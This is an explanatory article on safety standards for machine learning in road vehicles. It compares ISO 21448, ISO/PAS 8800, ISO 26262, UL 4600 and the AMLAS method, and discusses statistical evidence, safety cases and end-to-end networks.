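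The industry grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. At Level 4 it needs no backup driver under those conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

The 2019 document was meant for emergency systems and Levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, with the warning that "additional measures might be necessary". The 2022 standard is about three times as long and covers Levels 1 to 5, as well as remote operators whose decisions affect the car.

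This was a bigger step than the change in wording suggests, because the method relies heavily on the driver at the lower levels. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A simple limit on steering force, developed to ASIL D, prevents a violent swerve. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so the developers only have to show that drifts are rare, say one in 1,000 hours, which they can do with road tests. At Level 3 the driver may not be watching, so the perception system itself has to be extremely reliable, and the developers can no longer divide the work neatly between the two standards.

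For these levels, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for each component, but Werling and colleagues say it "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

The choice of example also reflects the document's origins in driver assistance. The 2019 document discusses emergency braking twice, both times in terms of needless braking, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of the full standard, still has an annex on false activations. This priority is sensible when a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but in a car without an attentive driver, missing a pedestrian matters at least as much as braking needlessly.

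### Machine learning in an annex

ISO explicitly includes the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in the scope of the 2022 standard. The standard's specific guidance on them is in Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", which took up about six pages in the 2021 draft. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirements.

Annex D.2 grew out of a two-page annex on "off-line training" (training that finishes before the network goes into use) in the 2019 document. There, ISO describes how developers collect data from test tracks, simulation and ordinary roads, label them, and check the labels, since people usually do the labelling by hand. They then train the network and measure its false detections and misses on the training data. Next, they test it on data collected and labelled separately, because the network may have learned coincidental patterns instead of the essential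 ones. ISO also recommends searching systematically for sources of bias, such as too narrow a choice of drivers or routes.

Any machine learning engineer would recognise most of this. The more distinctive suggestion is to treat the training process partly as a software tool that can introduce errors into a product. The older standard, ISO 26262, already has rules for qualifying such tools, so it would again cover some of the problem.

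The bibliography of the 2022 standard adds research on estimating a network's uncertainty, including a paper co-written by Salay and Czarnecki, and on explaining black-box models. These additions correspond to obstacles that researchers had identified in the meantime, but citing research falls well short of agreeing on a method.

The 2019 annex does not specify how much data is enough or what error rate is acceptable, and it leaves the pass mark for the second test to the developer. Mohseni and colleagues observed that the SOTIF approach treats a learned component as a black box and recommends improving its performance and robustness, which is itself a very hard problem. They also translated the scenario areas into machine learning terms, giving inputs unlike the training data as an example of Area 3. A developer cannot easily list the ways in which future images will differ from those already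 collected.

### When has a developer searched enough?

The main criticism of ISO 21448 is that it contains no procedure for showing that a developer has found enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios. A long search that finds nothing new may mean that little is left to find, or that the developer looked in the wrong places.

The best reply is that developers need to show only that the remaining risk is below the acceptance criterion, which does not require a complete list of hazardous scenarios. If test drives are a fair sample of real traffic, they will include unknown hazardous scenarios about as often as customers' drives do, so enough driving without dangerous behaviour is evidence that such scenarios are rare. The 2019 document uses its target this way, to decide when to stop testing, though it notes that the distance required can be impractically long.

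This reply is sound, but it depends on a representative sample. Someone still has to argue that the test drives reflect the roads, weather and behaviour that customers will meet, including next year's.

Werling and colleagues try to reduce the amount of driving needed by measuring each sensor's failures separately and combining the results. In a simplified example, where a car has three sensors and brakes only if at least two detect a pedestrian, this cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and an unknown scenario might well cause two of them to fail at once.

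Regulators were still discussing the question in September 2025. UNECE's *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025) records a presentation from Tsinghua University on how unknown scenarios persist "even after extensive testing". The speaker proposed a SOTIF index, which would measure how complete a developer's set of known unsafe scenarios is and how credible its tests for unknown ones are. Requirements would tighten in stages, as they have for exhaust emissions. An index would make companies easier to compare, but measuring completeness still requires estimating what is missing. Work on a revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles* project page.

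## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of a learned component?

Unusually for a safety standard, ISO/PAS 8800 concedes in its introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, because AI has so many uses in cars and the technology is changing so fast. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, which is ISO's term for a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO used the quoted wording in its public draft of August 2024 and kept it in the final text that December.

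A developer programming a braking algorithm at ASIL D can look up which techniques ISO 26262 highly recommends. For a pedestrian recogniser, ISO/PAS 8800 provides objectives, general requirements and a list of documents to produce at each stage, but developers have to make their own case for how much data is enough and what error rate is acceptable. Leaving these decisions to developers means the document goes out of date more slowly. But as with ISO 21448, two companies can follow it and get very different results, so a lot depends on whoever evaluates their arguments.

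### What the document covers

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in any series-production road vehicle except mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. ISO 21448 covers only functions that have to interpret the car's surroundings, so it excludes an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 includes.

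ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the rules of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It excludes hazard analysis because engineers already do that for the whole vehicle under the older standards.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 apply to different parts of a single system. Suppose ordinary code sharpens a camera image before a neural network detects pedestrians in it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network and the AI system as a whole. The sharpening code is part of that AI system, but developers treat it under ISO 26262 like any other program.

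### How a learned component comes to do harm

ISO proposes a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from, and derives safety requirements and countermeasures from it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, had published a model of this kind. Applied to a recogniser whose training images include few people with umbrellas, it works like this:

1. The gap in the training data is the root cause.
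2. Because of the gap, the network is bad at recognising people under umbrellas. This is the insufficiency.
3. On a rainy day, someone with an umbrella steps into the road and triggers it.
4. The network makes an error and reports an empty road.
5. If nothing later in the system corrects the error, the car may act unsafely.

The triggering condition and the insufficiency come from ISO 21448. Burton adds mostly to the two ends of the chain. Developers can remove a root cause before release by improving the data or the network's design. Once the car is on the road, further processing can still stop an error, for example by rejecting images unlike the training data or checking the result against a second calculation.

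ISO also groups root causes into classes and classifies errors by their effect on safety, so developers don't have to treat every wrong output the same way. The model helps developers organise what they know, but they can't use it to find a gap in the data that nobody has noticed.

### Requirements and architecture

The AI team starts from safety requirements that engineers have derived for the vehicle and allocated to the AI system. These requirements are usually too vague to test. Burton explains that to make "detect a pedestrian in the road" testable, developers have to state what characterises a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the network must still detect one, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate.

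Burton writes the ideal requirement as a contract that must hold for every input *i*:

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *M*(*i*) is the system's output. Whenever the assumptions *A* hold (say, the pedestrian is within 50 metres and at least half visible), the output must satisfy the guarantees *G* (say, the system places the pedestrian within a metre of the true position). Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so developers measure a failure rate instead:

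*λ* = (test inputs where *A* holds but *G* fails) / (test inputs where *A* holds)

They then require 1 − *λ* to exceed an acceptance criterion, the minimum share of inputs on which the guarantees must hold. If 100,000 test images satisfy the assumptions and the system fails on 20 of them, *λ* is 0.0002. This rate predicts failures on the road only if the test images reflect how often each situation occurs there, and Burton points out that nobody can fully know whether they do for a system as complex as a self-driving car. He therefore wants other evidence too, including tests aimed at the network's particular weaknesses and proof that the later processing catches errors.

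Developers may still be unable to make a convincing argument. Burton expects many applications to need tighter limits on where or when the function is available. As Skoglund and colleagues describe it, the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 allows for this. If the AI team can't find suitable data, or can't show that the system meets its requirements, the team goes back to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can restrict the operating conditions, add a different type of sensor or build in redundancy.

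The next step is choosing the architecture. In an annex to the draft, ISO lists measures such as redundant designs, ways of handling inputs unlike the training data, and maps of which parts of an image influenced the result. It also lists calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The annex also touches on value alignment. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that ISO gives this subject only a few short sections.

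### The dataset as a safety-related product

The clause on data is the longest in the main text. This makes sense because training data define much of what a learned component should do, as a specification does for ordinary software. ISO gives the dataset its own lifecycle, in which developers set its requirements and design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. Verification checks the dataset against its requirements, while validation checks whether it is fit for its intended use. ISO also calls for a safety analysis of the dataset.

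Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, turn this into concrete tests in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. One method they recommend is HAZOP, which process engineers have long used on chemical plants. Analysts go through a design with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" and consider what each would mean. For a dataset, "no" might prompt them to look for missing images of pedestrians at night, and "wrong" for false labels.

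Two of their sample requirements show what such tests can establish. The first requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated. The second allows at most 70% of an annotated pedestrian to be hidden, so an image fails if 70.1% of the pedestrian is hidden.

An engineer can check both requirements in minutes, but meeting them shows little about safety. Ten thousand annotated pictures of an empty motorway would meet the first, and a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet the second. Abbaspour and colleagues do expect reviewers to trace each requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system and to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate. The pass mark depends on that judgement, which is harder than checking either requirement.

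### Testing, operation and tools

Developers test the model together with the code around it, then the AI system on its own, and finally the AI system as part of the vehicle. Some methods, such as testing at boundary values, are also used for ordinary software. Skoglund and colleagues list others that suit machine learning better, such as adding noise to the input or using the network's mathematics to search for images it gets wrong. Developers can simulate rare situations, but then they have to show that the simulation corresponds to reality.

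Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failed test as serious, and hardly any network could pass under that rule. Skoglund and colleagues describe a more workable routine for the safety analysis. The team estimates how much a failed test matters for safety, looks for the root cause, and then changes the data, the model, the development process or the safety requirement itself. Changing the requirement is sometimes right, because it may have been stricter than the vehicle needs. But it is also the easiest way to turn a failure into a pass, so an assessor should look closely at any requirement that changed after a test.

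After the sale, manufacturers collect data from cars on the road, evaluate new risks and periodically review whether the assurance argument still holds. If they retrain the network, they have to validate and approve it again before it goes back into cars. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) reads this as mandatory for any modified AI system. Repeating these steps is a reasonable response to the instability of learned components, but it could be expensive for a company that wants to release a new model every few weeks.

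The last clause covers confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build and train models. It develops an idea that the 2019 SOTIF document only suggested. However, ISO excludes specific guidance on tools that use AI. That is a noticeable gap, because developers increasingly use AI models to label training images, and a systematic error in the labels would carry over into the network.

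### The gap analysis of ISO 26262

In Annex C, which is about seven pages long, the committee analyzes where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning. The draft covers Part 4 of ISO 26262, on development of the whole system, briefly and gives most of the space to Part 6, on software. This emphasis on software partly agrees with Salay and colleagues, who had also named the hazard analysis as a poor fit. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

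Annex C is only informative, like the machine learning annex in ISO 21448. A separate annex discusses how to identify software units within a system built on neural networks, which matters because a single artificial neuron is too small to test usefully.

The committee made one small change between the draft and the final text. The draft's introduction said to adapt Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262. Part 8 covers supporting processes such as tool qualification. The final version refers only to "relevant clauses" of the series, so developers have to work out which clauses apply.

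### Hands-off driving, from hazard to evidence

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, also at Qualcomm, worked through an example with illustrative numbers. In it, a Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, but they must still watch the road. A machine-learning perception module determines whether the car is on such a motorway.

The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road close to the motorway. The module mistakenly locates it on the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then follows a wrongly computed path out of its lane and hits another vehicle.

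Under ISO 26262, the team rated the hazard S2, E2 and C2. These add up to 6, which is below ASIL A, so ordinary quality management is enough. Under ISO 21448, however, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a closer look at the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that this risk was too high. Their main point is that developers should not exempt an AI component from safety analysis just because it has no ASIL under ISO 26262.

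They began with one requirement on the driving system, which was to use diverse sensing methods to make sure that the car is inside the permitted area. From this they derived nine requirements for the module, including these:

- It must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar.
- Its accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, the camera image is moderately noisy or the weather is mildly bad.
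- It must classify the car's location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- It must calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, so that the system alerts the driver and slows the car.

Some of the requirements come from general properties such as robustness. The one on confidence comes from analysing what happens if the module fails to notice that the car is leaving the permitted area. Each requirement must link to requirements on the dataset. A robustness requirement, for instance, would need test images with noise and rain.

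The developers then measure each of these figures in tests, use them to estimate how often the car would have a collision or leave the permitted area unsafely, and compare that estimate with a target for the vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again.

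The example shows the steps clearly, but the numbers don't fit together well. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 errors in that time, but the same requirement permits only one. The two figures could be closer if a long run of errors counts as one. The requirement is also only loosely tied to the vehicle's target. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet a target of one undesired event per million kilometres, no more than one false classification in a thousand could lead to such an event. Abbaspour and colleagues do not derive that factor. They choose the thresholds first and rely on testing to correct them.

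### Who sets the component's target?

Werling and colleagues, who described BMW's framework, argued in 2025 that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. They say those standards do not provide the means to do this for systems at Level 3 and above.

ISO 21448 is vague about how to break the target down, and ISO 26262 does not help, because it calls for developers to resolve every error they find. This lack of guidance matters more at higher levels of automation. In the hands-off example, an attentive driver may account for much of the missing factor of a thousand at Level 2, but at Level 3 the system itself has to achieve it.

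The closest ISO comes to an answer is in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, which assigns hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards and names ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving that was still in preparation, as another place for it. This is reasonable, because a document that covers everything from engine control to pedestrian detection could hardly prescribe how to distribute a vehicle's risk among its parts. But Werling and colleagues object less to where the task belongs than to the lack of a usable method in any of the three documents. BMW developed its own, which measures how often each component fails and simulates the effect on the whole car. Werling and colleagues found that most of its statistical methods work equally well with and without machine learning, so the gap may have more to do with automated driving than with AI.

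### A battery gauge

A simpler component avoids much of this difficulty. Skoglund and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE, studied a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough for this system because it has no complex sensors such as cameras.

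Skoglund and colleagues proposed putting the network inside a "safety cage", in which a simple monitor without AI reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks the network's estimate when it could lead to overheating. Developers can build the monitor to a high ASIL with conventional methods and apply ISO/PAS 8800 only to the network. This works fully only if the monitor catches every dangerous failure. They found some failures that the network would have to handle itself, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value, so the network still needed its own safety evidence.

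To gather some, they took an existing network trained on public laboratory data and corrupted its three inputs: voltage, current and temperature. Each input is a 64-bit number. In each experiment they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 while the battery discharged, and compared the network's estimates with those from clean data.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest, even though forcing bits to 0 had distorted the temperature readings most. The size of an input fault was therefore a poor guide to the error it caused. The effect also depended on how full the battery was. One voltage bit stuck at 1 made a significant difference only below about 44% charge, because above that level the bit was 1 anyway. Testing only a nearly full battery would not have revealed the problem.

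These results show that the network is sensitive to faulty input, but they don't show whether the system is safe. The researchers set no pass mark and left testing the monitor for later. Their data cover only discharging, while overcharging happens during charging. They believe the results illustrate that case too. If the monitor and the network share a voltage sensor, a stuck sensor could give both a wrong reading. A stuck bit is also a kind of malfunction that ISO 26262 has always covered. The questions that most needed ISO/PAS 8800, such as whether the training data represent an ageing battery in winter, remain open.

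### The cross-industry report and its successor

Many of ISO/PAS 8800's concepts also appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 Technical Report on functional safety and AI for all industries. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence produced it, not the road vehicle committee. TR 5469 observes that mature functional safety standards do not address AI and that some forbid it. It offers a way to determine when the existing standards are enough, based on how a system uses AI and how well developers can assure the technology.

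| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically (for example, diagnostics) |
| B1 | Used only during development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, where the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
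| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Kept separate, so that it cannot affect a safety function |

The technology falls into one of three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can compensate with additional methods. In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. One component can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

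At levels A to C, ISO/IEC consider only AI that has finished learning before it goes into use, and they offer no set of requirements for Class III technology. Level D permits any class, including systems that keep learning, because the separation provides the safety.

For Class II, ISO/IEC divide the work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. At each stage, developers define desirable properties, choose methods to achieve them and set acceptance criteria, which must fit into an overall argument. ISO/PAS 8800 makes much the same compromise.

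The line between Classes II and III matters most for a pedestrian recogniser. It is the hardest to draw, because it depends on whether the additional methods are good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 does not explicitly use the classes, although it relates its guidance to levels A1, A2 and C. A company that completes an assurance argument for a neural network is in effect claiming that the network belongs in Class II.

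The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is a three-part Technical Specification and, unlike the report, can contain requirements. The certification company Nemko Digital describes the report as the foundation for the specification. Part 1, which will contain the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, developers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* notice describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 will provide worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

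## What did the experts disagree about?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each company to argue that its own AI system is safe, and safety engineers had disagreed for years about whether that is wise. They also disagreed about whether to demand a numerical target, and about designs in which a single network does all the driving. Outsiders know these positions from papers, drafts and participants' accounts, but they don't know which companies or countries defended them in committee, because ISO's working groups keep their minutes confidential.

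### Method tables and safety cases

ISO 26262 guides programmers with tables of methods. Salay and colleagues reproduce the table on handling errors in a software architecture, where "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended and "o" means no recommendation either way.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
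| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

A developer can plan from such a table. An assessor can check the work against it without judging the quality of anyone's reasoning, and a carmaker can compare two suppliers fairly easily. But a committee can list only methods it already trusts, and it trusted few for neural networks.

ISO 26262 requires a safety case too, but companies have tended to assemble it from documents they had to produce anyway. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), Loba, Salem and colleagues consider this inadequate for automated vehicles, which need an explicit argument for why the remaining risk is reasonable.

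UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, starts from that argument. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US standards organisation, published the first edition in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman of the company Edge Case Research was a principal contributor to the text and sat on the panel that voted on it. The standard requires a safety case built from claims and gives developers long lists of topics to consider, but it sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk.

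The draft that went to the vote includes a claim that the vehicle's perception performs acceptably. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the developer must support this claim with at least two figures: how often the system misses real objects and how often it reports objects that aren't there. The developer decides how to test and may add other measures. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, acknowledge that the standard leaves even the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case.

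ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who need not come from outside the company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (Koopman, 2021) explains that this person mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team carry out the technical assessment. The company doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any third party. UL revised the assessment provisions in the second edition, in March 2022.

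After release, the company tracks safety performance indicators, which measure both whether the vehicle behaves safely and whether the assumptions in the safety case are true (Edge Case Research, 2020). Suppose a safety case assumes that a robotaxi will meet a pedestrian on a motorway no more than once in a million kilometres. If the fleet meets one every 100,000 kilometres, part of the argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. This is one of the better ideas in UL 4600, because a company can discover that its reasoning was wrong before an accident happens.

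In the 2019 presentation that also criticised SOTIF, Intel called UL 4600 "A Checklist for Safety Reports" and asked who decides whether an argument is sufficient. Under the first edition, that was largely the company itself, together with an assessor it might employ. Koopman defended the standard by saying that it tests whether an explanation is credible without tying anyone to a technology that may soon be out of date. He also expected most teams to keep using ISO 26262 underneath it. Uber's self-driving unit, which published its own safety case framework in 2019, took a similar view. Its representative told Mobility Engineering, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that "Anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do" and that developers should consider more prescriptive guidelines as well.

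### A process for building the argument

Loba and colleagues make a more practical criticism, which is that UL 4600 has criteria for judging a safety case but no process for constructing one. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides such a process for a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages using a network that finds road signs in camera images:

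1. **Scope.** The team works out how the network's errors could cause harm in this particular car. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it applies a sign for traffic leaving the motorway to the main carriageway, the car may stop there.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates the car's safety requirements into requirements on the network.
3. **Data.** It specifies the data for training and testing, and justifies the choice.
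4. **Training.** It justifies how it created the model.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on images that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** It checks that the model still meets the requirements in the car. The car's computer may need a compressed version with less precise weights, for instance, so the team repeats the tests on that version.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template whose blanks the team fills with its own claims and evidence. If verification reveals a weakness under certain conditions, the team may return to earlier stages to tighten the requirements and collect more data.

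Researchers have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. In a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, problems emerged only after deployment. The software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis. A safety argument can therefore omit a hazard even if it is sound for every hazard it covers.

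Paterson and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has settled how to define precise measures for the network's safety requirements, or how to justify the choice of data from a safety perspective. A method table would ideally supply these details. AMLAS sets out what a developer should argue and in what order, but not how much evidence is enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 ended up close to York's approach, and Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS supported. An annex gives an example argument pattern for supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples. The pattern uses "assurance claim points" to mark where a separate argument gives reasons to trust part of the main one. For example, the main argument might cite a test in which the network missed one pedestrian in 10,000. A claim point there could lead to an argument that the test set's labels were accurate.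 BSI has since worked through an example of ISO/PAS 8800, from the scope of the AI system to its assurance argument.

### Arguing for a decision already made

The most serious objection to safety cases is that a company can decide to release a product first and then write an argument for it. Critics often cite the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the main dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) points out that the same review judged that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The accident is therefore evidence against poorly prepared safety cases, but it may also suggest that good ones can prevent accidents.

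The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. She also objects that companies write safety cases too late to influence the design, and treat them as paperwork. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write.

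Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. They too review evidence from a manufacturer that wants approval, but they also check the design against detailed technical rules, which limit how much a persuasive argument can sway them. Developers of neural networks have few such rules to satisfy.

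Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, but in *Safety Cases* they describe the evidence for the method's value as poor and confirmation bias as a credible concern. They reject the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. They add that few safety activities have good evidence behind them, because their effects are so hard to measure. So they would rather compare safety cases with the alternatives, including highly prescriptive standards for particular industries. Researchers have barely begun to make that comparison.

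Prescribed methods do not remove the bias either. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports from experience that writing the safety argument last is widespread in the car industry, and that people can read ISO 26262 as permitting it. A team that gathers the required documents first tends to build its argument around whatever evidence it has. UL 4600 is easier to read as having the safety case guide development from the start.

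Hawkins would make the search for counterarguments part of the process. In his example of an insulin pump, the developers have to stop after each step of the argument and look for two kinds of challenge. One is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the argument says cannot happen. The other is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the claim is true. For instance, the tests may have used an older version of the pump's software. Independent reviewers then examine the whole safety case.

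This is better than hoping that engineers will be objective, but most of the people looking for challenges still work for the company that wants to sell the pump. Hawkins illustrates the method but doesn't test whether teams that use it find more hazards. So the objection stands, even though safety cases have largely prevailed over prescribed methods in practice. Loba and colleagues (2026) note that international regulation now requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles. Prescribed methods are still required in places, since the ordinary code around a neural network has to follow the tables in ISO 26262.

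### A number for safety

An assessor could judge a safety case more easily if it had to conclude with a number, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures. But demonstrating a low rate takes a lot of driving.

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently of one another at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of driving *n* hours without any is

*P*(no failures) = e^(−*λn*)

If testers see no failures in *n* hours, they can reject, at 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

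e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, under which zero failures in *n* hours supports a failure rate below about 3/*n*. To support a target of one failure in 100 million hours, a company needs about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the network.

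Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap". Their way out is to test each component separately, as in their three-sensor braking example. There, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate the sensors' failure probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors fail together. If failures are independent, the probability of this is roughly

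(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000. Testing the whole car without looking inside would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

But suppose that dense fog blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The car then fails about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, and 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem. By the rule of three, showing that joint failures occur less than once in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 encounters without one. The saving therefore depends on good engineering reasons to believe that a camera, a radar and a laser scanner fail from different causes. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their full framework also examines how failures depend on one another.

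Experts disagree just as much about the safety target. Many in the industry favour a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated driving should cause less harm overall than human driving. BMW's framework aims for this, as does a paper by carmakers, suppliers and technology companies, published by BMW Group. The target is attractive because it is easy to explain, and because insisting on perfection could keep cars that would save lives off the road.

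A company still has to choose the right human drivers for the comparison. BMW's first Level 3 system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, so accident rates for all roads and speeds would be a misleading baseline. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the robotaxi company, describes how hard it is to find comparable data for the conditions in which an automated car operates. The company must also decide whether to compare the car with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, or with a careful driver.

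A favourable balance can also leave some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but ten more pedestrians would die. ISO 26262 would not allow this trade, because it requires developers to deal with each hazard separately. UL 4600 puts more weight on the total and strongly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle. Neither approach seems sufficient by itself. A company can meet the limit for every hazard and still have so many hazards that the total risk is too high.

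The alternative to a measured rate is an argument from design and process. ISO 26262 distinguishes a product argument, which relies on features of the system, from a process argument, which relies on how people developed and assessed it. For example, a company can argue that an independent monitor limits the car's braking, or that reviewers traced every requirement to a test. This evidence is available before a car has driven millions of kilometres, and it helps with rare events that test drivers may never meet. However, nobody can say how much a given review reduces the risk from a neural network, so a persuasive argument may still be far too weak.

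ISO settled on using both numerical targets and qualitative arguments. The final text of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section titled "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", and an annex to the draft describes typical performance measures for machine learning. But ISO did not set a single failure rate for all AI systems. The minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member pressed for common targets for particular functions.

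Lawmakers may be less reluctant to choose a benchmark. UL Standards & Engagement, the organisation behind UL 4600, reports that the BUILD America 250 Act, a US bill on autonomous trucks, would require manufacturers to make a safety case. They would have to argue that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without the automated system. The bill thus combines the human-driver benchmark with the method backed by UL 4600's side of the debate.

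### One network from sensors to steering

Werling and colleagues' calculation works only if engineers can test parts of the car separately. In a conventional design, one component detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. End-to-end learning replaces all three components with a single network.

Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end networks in 2017. Their main argument was that ISO 26262 relies on a stable hierarchy of components, which an assessor can understand one at a time. An end-to-end network has layers, but these don't correspond to jobs such as finding the lane. Even if researchers find a region that seems to do that job, it may disappear the next time the developer trains the network. ISO 26262 also tells developers to keep components small and focused, and a single network that does everything is neither. In some cases, an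 end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training data than a design with separate parts.

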